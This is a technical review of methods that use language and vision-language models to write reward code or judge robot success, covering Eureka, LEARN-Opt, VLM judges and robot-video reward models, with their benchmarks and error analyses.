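Eureka and DrEureka both need a human-written fitness function before they can start. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, consider this the method's main limitation, because Eureka refines rewards automatically but cannot define good performance. GPT-4 writes the candidate rewards that policies learn from, and the fitness function determines which one is selected. The method automates the trial and error of reward design that most designers do by hand.

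A test of success is usually much easier to write than a dense reward, and for most of Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks the test is one short line. A policy often can't learn directly from such a test because of the bootstrap problem, but the test can easily be used to rank finished policies. Eureka also keeps the test separate from the training reward, as Booth and colleagues recommend.

Any fault in the test carries over into the result. A larger search makes this worse, because among 400 rewards there is a greater chance that one produces a policy that exploits the fault, and the search then selects that reward. Krcah's jumping creatures came about in the same way. Another example is DoorOpenInward, a task in Eureka's benchmark. Its written description is of hands closing an open door, apparently because somebody swapped two descriptions. But its fitness function gives 1 if the door handles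 are more than half a metre apart, so a policy that closed the door as described would score 0.

Other goals can't be written as a one-line test. Yu and colleagues mention "walk gracefully" as an instruction that is hard to turn into a reward, and a neatly folded shirt is no easier. DrEureka's safety instruction works around the same problem. The researchers wanted a robot that doesn't wear itself out, but the fitness function didn't measure this, so they had to ask for it in words.

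### Replacing the fitness function

Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka with a person in place of the fitness function. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round for a running humanoid, and the person described what the trained policy did. The first policy moved in squat jumps, the second waddled with its torso close to the ground, and the third hopped on one foot. In the next version, GPT-4 dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting policy with videos of the best one from the automatic search, whose fitness function measured only speed. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran more slowly, because they cared about more than speed.

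This took only four comments. Even in a full search, watching one minute of video for each of 400 policies would take a person just under seven hours per task, far less than scoring every episode of a single *CriticHack* training run. Reward code reduces the amount of human judging because people judge each policy once instead of judging all the episodes it learned from. But the search has to wait for the person after every round, and a minute of video can miss a rare failure. The last comment also required someone who could read the code, which weakens the idea that any user could do this.

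LEARN-Opt, a system by Cardenoso and Caarls, uses LLMs to define success as well as to write rewards. It starts from written descriptions of the robot and the goal. LLMs write a batch of candidate rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and LLMs then devise the metrics that the software uses to rank the policies. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, even with cheap LLMs. However, the average candidate failed, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

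LEARN-Opt saves researchers from writing a test, but someone still has to trust or check the test it produces. If an LLM misunderstands the task, it may build the same mistake into both the reward and the test, and the test then won't reveal it. For a task like the kettle, an LLM could easily use the distance between spout and bucket, as the human designers did. Researchers still need a measure from outside the system to find out whether the chosen policy is any good.

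A VLM can also replace the human judge by comparing images of the robot with the written goal. Cardenoso and Caarls object that VLMs are expensive to run and struggle with tasks that have several steps in sequence. If the VLM judges only finished policies, it needs to watch only a few hundred videos per task. Its errors are a bigger concern, because a search selects policies the VLM overrates. Suppose a VLM wrongly passes 2% of failed policies, and its errors are independent. Among 16 failed policies, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.98^{16}$, or 28%. If all 80 policies in a full Eureka run fail, the chance is 80%.

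### Why one attempt is not enough

A simpler method is to ask an LLM for one reward and train on it, with no search and no fitness function. Wang and colleagues tested this, mostly in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares using a few actions such as turning, stepping forward and picking things up. In the DoorKey tasks, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal square. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the refined version, the LLM could revise its reward up to three times, each after a trial run of 500 episodes. The table gives success rates averaged over ten repetitions.

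| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |

A reward the LLM wrote in one attempt lowered performance on tasks such as LavaGap, where the sparse reward already worked fairly well. Where the sparse reward hardly worked at all, the LLM's reward helped a great deal, but unpredictably. On DoorKey-8×8, the average success rate was 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47 points, since many runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained policies on every combination of five rewards and five random seeds. They attributed 96%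 of the variation to which reward the LLM had written, though with a wide margin of error (66–100%).

The researchers read the generated code and found two common faults. The more damaging one, which they call reward flooding, is a small bonus paid at every step that adds up to more than the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward paid 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. An invented reward for the cup and the sink shows the same fault:

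```python
def reward(holding_cup, cup_in_sink):
    r = 0.0
    if holding_cup:
        r += 0.02    # paid at every step
    if cup_in_sink:
        r += 1.0     # paid once, then the episode ends
    return r
```

An arm that picks up the cup, carries it for 30 steps and puts it in the sink earns $30\times0.02+1=1.6$. An arm that holds the cup for all 200 steps of the episode earns 4. With discounting at 0.99 per step, the totals are 1.26 and 1.73, so holding the cup still earns more. If the program gave a reward of 0.2 once, for the first grasp, finishing would earn 1.2 and holding on would earn 0.2. Popov's brick-holding arm had the same incentive, so both LLMs and people make this mistake.

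The second fault is that the LLM misreads the interface. In these grid worlds, action 0 means "turn left", but some rewards treated the action numbers as compass directions. Others used variables that did not exist. When Wang and colleagues gave the LLM a complete description of the interface, these errors disappeared from the rewards used in training. This fix takes little work, but someone has to write the description.

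### How much the refinement helped

On DoorKey-8×8, one refinement run began with a reward that gave 0.01 per step for holding the key before the door was open. The policy succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. After the LLM replaced that bonus with a reward for progress across the room, the success rate rose to 67%. It reached 78% after the next revision and 99% with the final version and full training.

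Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain in such a sequence came from general warnings about common faults rather than from the LLM learning from feedback. The revision prompts included these warnings, but the one-attempt prompt did not. When the researchers removed the warnings and the diagnosis and left only the numbers, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they put back only the general warnings, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%, respectively.

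They then gave both versions the same warnings and the same full description of the interface, and added two stronger models.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
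| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With ten repetitions and results this variable, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 15 points, so refinement may still help. The results do show that a good prompt helps a lot even without refinement, and that stronger models still sometimes write a poor reward at the first attempt. A small Eureka-style search with the same number of LLM calls and training episodes did slightly better than refinement with Haiku on both tasks (98.4% and 61.7%), but these differences weren't significant either. The LLM calls for this part of the study cost less than ten dollars, so training and testing the policies is likely to be the main expense.

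This variability makes the fitness function hard to do without, because something has to distinguish the rewards that work from those that fail. In the grid worlds, the simulator did this by reporting whether the agent had reached its goal.

Wang and colleagues also ran their method without such a report, on two simulated running robots. Their software raised an alarm for reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. A running task has no moment of success, so the success rate was always zero, while the rewards were around 2,000. The alarm therefore went off in every round, and the LLM responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the alarm with a check on whether the reward was rising or falling over time, which ended the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. For one of the robots, a one-legged hopper,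 training longer on the standard reward scored 882, compared with 525 for the original refinement method with the same number of episodes.

This evidence comes mainly from grid worlds. The study also included two simulated arms that had to reach a point, but their gains were smaller, from 65.0% to 77.0% with one attempt and from 6.5% to 12.8% with refinement. Grid worlds have no friction or slipping grasps, and the reward program can look up which object the agent is carrying. The studies by Yu, Xie and Ma used physical robots but relied on simulators, where reward code can also look up the state of objects. Xie's arm used a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were, but only as input for an already trained policy. In all of these studies, the reward code ran only inside a simulator.

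## General-purpose vision-language models as judges

Reward code needs the positions of objects such as cups, which it can read directly from a simulator but not in the real world. A vision-language model (VLM) needs only the camera images and the written instruction. Because its training covers a huge range of subjects, it can in principle judge a new task without new labels, sensors or code. Researchers have tried four ways to get a score from a VLM: measuring how well an image matches a sentence, asking whether the task succeeded, asking which of two images is better, and estimating how much of the task is done. Experiments up to 2024 used models far weaker than today's, so their success rates are out of date, but all four methods are still in use or under study.

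### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP is a model with one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. During training on captioned pictures, the networks learn to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward. If $g$ is the vector for the instruction and $v(s)$ is the vector for an image of state $s$, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

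$$R(s)=\frac{g\cdot v(s)}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v(s)\rVert}$$

In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had eight tasks, each described in a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. It succeeded every time on five tasks, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded in 64% of episodes at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one standing normally, and CLIP probably could not tell them apart.

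The result also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original graphics, the trained humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera position raised it to 100%. Of four CLIP models used as the reward for kneeling, only the largest led to any successes.

*RoboCLIP* (2023) compares whole videos instead of single images. In its original version, the robot gets one reward at the end of each episode, equal to the similarity between the episode's video and either a written description or a video of a demonstration. This score has no natural threshold for success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated arm and found that scores for successful demonstrations of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Cosine scores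 on single images are also coarse. *Preference VLM* (2025) found that they only partly followed an expert's progress during an episode, so its method adds human feedback.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as whether the robot inserted a gear. For robot tasks, an episode counted as a success only if the answer was no for the first clip and yes for the last, so the robot got no credit for a task that was already complete when it started.

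The researchers fine-tuned their model, Flamingo, on human success labels, using about 547,000 recordings for a simulated household. It worked better than purpose-built detectors with unfamiliar instructions and camera views. But Rocamonde and colleagues pointed out at the time that nobody had trained a policy on its answers, so it was unclear whether they would be reliable enough for that.

Newer VLMs can answer the same question without fine-tuning. Gumbsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, five frames from an episode and asked it to output only 1 for success or 0 for failure.

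### Comparing two images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapts Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from human comparisons by replacing the human with a VLM. During policy training, the software stores camera images and draws random pairs from them. It first prompts the VLM to describe both images and compare how well each achieves the goal. It then prompts the VLM to convert that answer into a choice of the first image, the second, or neither if there is no difference. The software discards the pairs labelled "neither" and trains a reward model on the remaining choices, as in the original method.

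The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope, where the object's shape is hard to describe in reward code. Comparisons worked better than asking the VLM for scores between 0 and 1, which were noisy and inconsistent. A single image can't show movement, so a follow-up, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), gives the VLM the first, middle and last image of each segment.

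A VLM comparing two images can choose one even when neither shows a success. If the cup is on the floor in both, for example, the VLM can choose the image where it is nearer the sink. Such comparisons are useful early in training, when the robot never succeeds and a yes-or-no judge would reject every attempt. But comparisons alone can't measure how often a policy succeeds.

### Estimating progress

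A VLM can also estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When it sees the frames in their original order, it tends to give rising numbers largely regardless of what they show. Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method of *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), therefore shuffles the frames before asking. The shuffled frames of a drawer opening could equally show a drawer closing, so GVL also tells the VLM which frame came first.

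GVL worked much better with large proprietary models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers. Their method shows the VLM the video up to time $t$, together with a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. It ignores the written answer and uses the probability that the VLM gives to the word "True":

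$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The absolute values mean little. For 150 successful episodes with the correct instruction, the average was −1.68, or a probability of about 19%. A threshold of 50% would have rejected most of them. But when the researchers paired the same videos with instructions from other tasks, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.6%, so the score depends on the instruction.

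The researchers also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that a VLM shown an apple gives the word "apple" in "peel the apple" a high probability, whether or not anyone is peeling it. Even the better version is sensitive to formatting, and putting the prompt in a chat format can make it much less accurate.

TOPReward needs no training, and its scores were useful for weighting demonstrations, one of the less risky uses of a score. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a small real arm and gave more weight to moments that were followed by a rise in the score. Across 60 trials, with partial credit for subtasks, the resulting policies earned 40.7 points, compared with 28.7 for plain imitation of the same demonstrations.

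### Value-order correlation

Researchers usually test progress estimates by value-order correlation (VOC), which compares the order of the scores with the order of the frames. If $d_k$ is the difference between frame $k$'s rank by score and its rank by time, and no two of the $K$ frames have the same score, then

$$\mathrm{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

A VOC of 1 means each frame scored higher than the one before, and −1 means each scored lower. If five frames score 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the second and third scores are out of order, so VOC is $1-12/120=0.9$.

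On 497 successful episodes, TOPReward scored 0.94 with the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models, and GVL scored 0.32 with the same model. This gap is not decisive, because the score measures only whether frames are put in the right order. A program that ignores the images and returns the time since the episode began would score 1 for any robot and any instruction.

VOC also ignores how high the scores are. A judge whose scores rise from 0 to 0.1 gets the same VOC as one whose scores rise from 0 to 1, even though the first judge's scores never get high enough to indicate success. Because researchers normally compute VOC on successful episodes, a judge can do well without being tested on failures such as a dropped cup. Chen, Harrison and colleagues themselves warn against treating VOC as a test of whether a judge follows the instruction.

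A separate test used 150 successful and 129 failed episodes. When episodes were ranked by the VOC of GVL's estimates, a randomly chosen success outranked a randomly chosen failure 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A success score built from TOPReward's probabilities and a direct yes-or-no question did so 94% of the time with the smaller Qwen3-VL model and 97% with the larger. The smaller model had scored higher on VOC, 0.94 to 0.86.

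### When success is rare

Even a judge that separates successes from failures fairly well can give most of its rewards to failures when successes are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 50, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. It then rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so only about a third of its rewards are correct. The judge is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, fewer than the 950 that a judge would get right by always answering "failure".

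If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, the share of rewards that the robot has earned is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If the policy succeeded half the time, 90% of the same judge's rewards would go to real successes. To keep that share at 90% with a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the judge could accept only about 0.5% of failures. New policies mostly fail, so a judge's rewards are least reliable at the start of training.

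A VLM tends to make the same mistake on similar images, which can harm training more than random errors would. If the errors were random, a policy with success rate $p$ would receive an average reward of $0.1+0.8p$ per episode, so succeeding more often would still increase its reward. But suppose all 95 false positives come from episodes in which the arm holds the cup above the sink, and the judge accepts every such episode. Holding the cup there then gets a reward of 1, while putting it in the sink gets 0.9 on average, and the arm already holds it above the sink almost twice as often as it puts it in. Training will make the arm hold the cup above the sink more and more often.

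A judge that rejected half of the 50 successes and every failure would give only 25 rewards, but all of them would be for successes.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found evidence for this difference in two games and a grid world. They trained agents on each environment's own sparse reward plus a bonus for behaviour whose embedding was similar to that of an instruction. The bonus did not help, even though they had fine-tuned the VLMs on expert play. In the grid world, agents scored 24.9 without the bonus and 12.4 or 19.4 with it, depending on the reward model. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they scored 16.8 without it and 9.4 or 10.8 with it.

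Rewards based on the similarity between a recording and an instruction can be high even when the agent has failed. One cause is that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors are similar even though the outcomes differ. Another is that an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a high score just for picking up the tool. The similarity stayed high when researchers reversed a recording, negated its instruction or cut off half of a two-part task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent has to fetch a key, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

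To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues tested two flawed versions of a perfect reward. Adding small one-time rewards in the wrong places did more harm than removing some of the correct rewards.

Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with

$$r=\max\bigl(\mathbf 1[\text{similarity}\ge q]-f,\ 0\bigr)$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold $q$, which the researchers set using examples that match their instructions. The agent gets this reward only once per instruction. The second term, $f$, is the fraction of time steps in which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold. If $f$ is 0.4, the reward drops to 0.6, on the assumption that a signal this common is probably wrong. But once a policy really does succeed often, the same deduction reduces rewards it deserves.

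With one of the two reward models, BiMI raised the grid-world score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the *Crafter* score from 9.4 to 8.0. The researchers also combined BiMI with a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It is fairer to compare that combination with the curiosity bonus alone.

| Training reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Grid world | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
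| Curiosity bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Curiosity bonus and VLM reward | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Curiosity bonus, VLM reward and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The corrected VLM reward was clearly worth adding in one of the three environments. In *Crafter*, agents did much better without it.

### Rising reward without success

Gumbsch and colleagues observed the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Qwen3-VL judged every time step. As the policy trained on these judgements, its predicted reward rose, but its true success rate stayed at zero.

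The VLM's errors on demonstrations of the task suggest why. It judged the task complete in 5.3% of the moments before the nut was on the peg, but in only 0.6% of the moments when the nut was on it. It often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut, so a policy could earn more reward by stopping there than by finishing the task.

Their repair, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the VLM as it is.

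1. The software takes three successful demonstrations and cuts each into clips that end at successive time steps. Every clip has a label for whether the task was complete by its end.
2. The VLM judges the clips using the current instruction.
3. A second VLM sees a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and rewrites the instruction.
4. The software keeps the new version if it improves the share of failures rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes accepted.
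5. After 100 rewrites, the search starts again. The best instruction from ten such searches becomes the judge's instruction for the whole of training.

Because accepted successes have a weight of only 0.01, rejecting one more percentage point of failures offsets almost any loss of accepted successes. This is sensible when success is rare, but an instruction that rejected everything would score 1 out of a possible 1.01. Repeating the search is meant to avoid getting stuck on such an instruction.

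| Task | Successes accepted, before and after | Failures accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

The zeros in the last column are probably too optimistic, because they come from the same demonstrations that the software used to choose the instruction. The failures are also all unfinished moments from successful demonstrations, and none shows that the arm has knocked over the can or picked up something else.

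Even so, policies trained with the new instructions did better. On four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward beat every other VLM reward the researchers tried, raising success rates by up to 40%. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it worked nearly as well as training on the simulator's measure of success.

Some of the instructions misdescribe the task or the scene. The researchers ran the search three times for the task of closing a box with a lid, and two of the resulting instructions required the robot to lift the box off the table, which the task does not involve. Another instruction calls a blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording matches how the VLM perceives the scene. Different instructions for the same task led to similar success rates, but someone who only read the instructions would probably reject some that work.

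The method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, this time with ten demonstrations. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success rule. The arm held the lid throughout, so the rule only had to check whether the gripper had come within a few centimetres of the right position. This made the experiment easy to verify, but joint encoders could have scored the task without a VLM, so a towel or a loose cup would be a harder test.

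### The same video in other words

Demo2Reward works because a VLM's verdict depends heavily on the wording of the instruction, but that dependence is a weakness when nobody has tuned the wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how much a video's score changes when only the wording of the instruction changes. Their benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions (about nine per recording), which were checked for meaning.

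Rewording a task could change a VLM's verdict on the same video from failure to success. Some paraphrases changed a word, some changed the grammar, and others replaced the action with its goal, as when "put the cup in the sink" became "the cup should end up in the sink". The problem was widespread in both proprietary and open VLMs and grew worse as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it, but reward models trained on robot recordings were considerably more stable.

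When a robot learns many tasks, two users who ask for the same thing in different words could train different behaviour. Wording also affects comparisons between policies, because a lenient wording for one task and a strict one for another can make the first task look easier. A laboratory could average the score over several paraphrases, but it would have to pay for every extra query.

*GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on grid worlds, reports that VLM verdicts change with irrelevant differences in wording, the order of the evidence and how the scene is drawn. It suggests that VLMs often fail to track how each action changes the scene.

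The choice of camera matters even more once a policy is training. A VLM with a single view can be fooled in the same way that people were by Christiano's simulated hand. For example, an arm that holds a cup between the camera and the sink can appear to have put the cup in the sink. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from several viewpoints, because an instruction tuned to one view may fail if the camera or the lighting changes.

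### How the newest models do

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) tested recent general-purpose models on robot recordings. The table gives results from four of its tests. The first is VOC on unfamiliar recordings. The second is the average error on 2,831 episodes that people had scored from 1 to 5. The third is the share of failure steps that each model found in 40 episodes with a two-armed robot, in which people had labelled every half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure. The fourth is the error, on a scale from 0 to 100, when a model graded an episode against a written list of steps with points for each.

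| Model | VOC | Error on 1–5 score | Failure steps found | Error with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.997 | 0.55 | 0% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.993 | 0.78 | 1.0% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.986 | 0.83 | 11.7% | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.986 | 0.88 | 0.3% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.997 | 0.68 | 0.3% | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.971 | 0.87 | 3.3% | 8.9 |

All six models score nearly perfectly on VOC, so VOC no longer separates good judges from bad ones. GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest VOC but found none of the failure steps.

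Despite that zero, GPT-6 Astra was the best of the general models at picking out bad actions of any kind. In one example, it described a component falling but did not label the moment a failure. It seems to notice many mistakes but underrate how serious they are. It can also be too strict. When a robot toppled a bottle without knocking it off the table, people scored the attempt 3 out of 5 for partial progress, while GPT-6 Astra scored it 1.

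The rubric results are the most encouraging. GPT-6 Astra came within 3.6 points of the human grade on average when a rubric broke the task into steps and fixed the points in advance. The test had only 40 episodes from ten tasks, and a person had to write each rubric, but the same rubric can be used for every later attempt at that task. All of these results come from scoring existing recordings, and no policy was being trained against any of the models.

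Cost is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Leng and colleagues paid $88.49 per hour of video to have GPT-6 Astra write detailed, timestamped captions at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, captioning as many episodes as in one *CriticHack* training run (5,040) would cost about $7,400 if each lasted one minute. A single verdict per episode should be much cheaper than captions for every action.

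Leng and colleagues at NVIDIA also fine-tuned a much smaller model on robot recordings with human labels. It detected 53.3% of the failure steps, far more than any general model, but also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. The benchmark probably favoured this model, since NVIDIA built both.

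## Reward models trained on robot video

MT-Opt's success detectors were accurate but needed thousands of new labels for every task. General-purpose VLMs need no new labels, but they misjudge grasps, contacts and whether a task is finished. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid both problems by training visual critics on recordings of many different robots, usually starting from an existing VLM. A laboratory could then download one model and use it to score unlabelled tasks.

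The main obstacle is a shortage of recorded failures. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a widely used public collection, has about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot, and Lee and colleagues treat every episode they take from it as a success. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) explains that most robot learning imitates experts, so researchers filter failures out of their datasets or don't publish them. Recording deliberate failures takes up robot time and can damage the hardware. But a reward model trained only on successes can fit its data perfectly by giving every video the maximum score, or scores that rise as the video plays.

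### Making failures out of successes

The simplest way to make a failure is to play part of a successful video backwards. ReWiND, whose scores were less accurate than SARM's on T-shirt folding, uses this method. In a video of an arm carrying a cup to the sink, rewinding the second half makes the arm seem to take the cup back to the counter. Tian and colleagues write ReWiND's training error as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\bigl(r_t-\tfrac{t}{T}\bigr)^2+\bigl(r_t^-\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

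where $r_t$ is the score for frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames, and $r_t^-$ is the score for frame $t$ of an artificial failure. Minimising this error makes the scores rise steadily to 1 on successes and pushes them towards 0 on the failures.

Robo-Dopamine trains a VLM on pairs of frames, some in their original order and some rewound, to estimate how far the task moved forward or back between them. Adding up these estimates gives a progress score. According to Liang and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine needs a picture of the finished task as well as an instruction, and must be fine-tuned on one example of each new task. Both requirements reintroduce some human work for each task.

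Lee and colleagues keep the same video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that. It is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did move the pepper, and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Their software generates these alternative instructions automatically.

1. GPT-5 mini describes the objects in the video and what the robot does.
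2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A small language model writes out each instruction.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the scores against the video and rejects any set that is inconsistent.

The scores follow a fixed rubric, which looks only at how the episode ends.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
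| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The software also cuts successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and keeps the original instruction. The whole process is too slow to score episodes during reinforcement learning, so the researchers used it once, to label training data for smaller, faster models. The 45,072 training examples include 7,337 from RoboArena, a shared project in which people score policies on real robots, and some of these show real failures.

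None of these methods reproduces real robot accidents. A relabelled or shortened video shows a competent robot that does a different task or stops early. A rewound video shows a robot smoothly undoing its work, whereas a cup that slips out of a gripper falls much faster than an arm would carry it back.

### RoboReward and its benchmark

Before building their dataset, Lee and colleagues tested which kind of score works best for reinforcement learning. On three simulated tasks, policies trained on a learned progress score did almost as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, whether the score was continuous or ran from 1 to 5. Policies trained on a learned yes-or-no score did clearly worse. One likely reason is that a progress score that is off by one can still separate a near miss from a complete failure, while a mistaken yes gives a failed attempt the same reward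 as a success.

The correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policies it trained comes from the same three tasks. The researchers compared an untrained VLM with versions of a reward model saved at different stages of training, so the models ranged from poor to good. A small difference in accuracy between two good models may be a much weaker predictor of policy performance.

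They then trained two reward models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, from versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared these with 20 other VLMs on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot whose task descriptions don't appear in the training data. The measure is the mean absolute error,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the model's score for episode $i$ and $r_i$ is the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

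The benchmark divides the episodes into 23 groups by source, and the overall error is the average of the group errors. The last two columns give each model's error on its best and worst groups.

| Model | Overall error | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
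| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.600 | 1.250 |

Every model was accurate on some robots and poor on others, so the average doesn't reliably predict how well a model will score recordings of a particular laboratory's arm. Training on robot data increased the error on some groups of recordings. The 8B model's error rose from 1.085 to 1.394 on recordings of two arms reaching for and unfolding a towel, and from 0.700 to 1.200 on recordings of an arm that sets a table and makes coffee.

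The "human-verified" labels are also not fully independent, because the one person who checked each example could see the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it. The researchers discarded rejected examples, which probably removed many ambiguous cases and made the benchmark easier than real use. The checking process may also have favoured GPT-5 mini, although that model also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena episodes, which people scored.

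### Human and automated rewards on a real arm

Lee and colleagues also used a physical robot arm to compare rewards from RoboReward with rewards from a person. The tasks were to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. They started from a policy that rarely succeeded at either and improved it with DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while each model gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end of the episode. The researchers then tested each policy in 20 trials per task.

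| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly worked as a reward on both tasks. The human reward did better, with 15 successes against 10 on the monkey task and 18 against 16 on the other, but chance could explain those differences in 20 trials each. Chance in the trials is much less likely to explain RoboReward's 10 successes against Gemini's 2 on the monkey task, though repeated training runs might have turned out differently.

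Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was trained on robotics data but still made simple mistakes. It gave a score of 5 to an episode in which the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video in which the drawer stayed shut, it reported that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It seems to have reported what usually happens after a gripper reaches for a handle.

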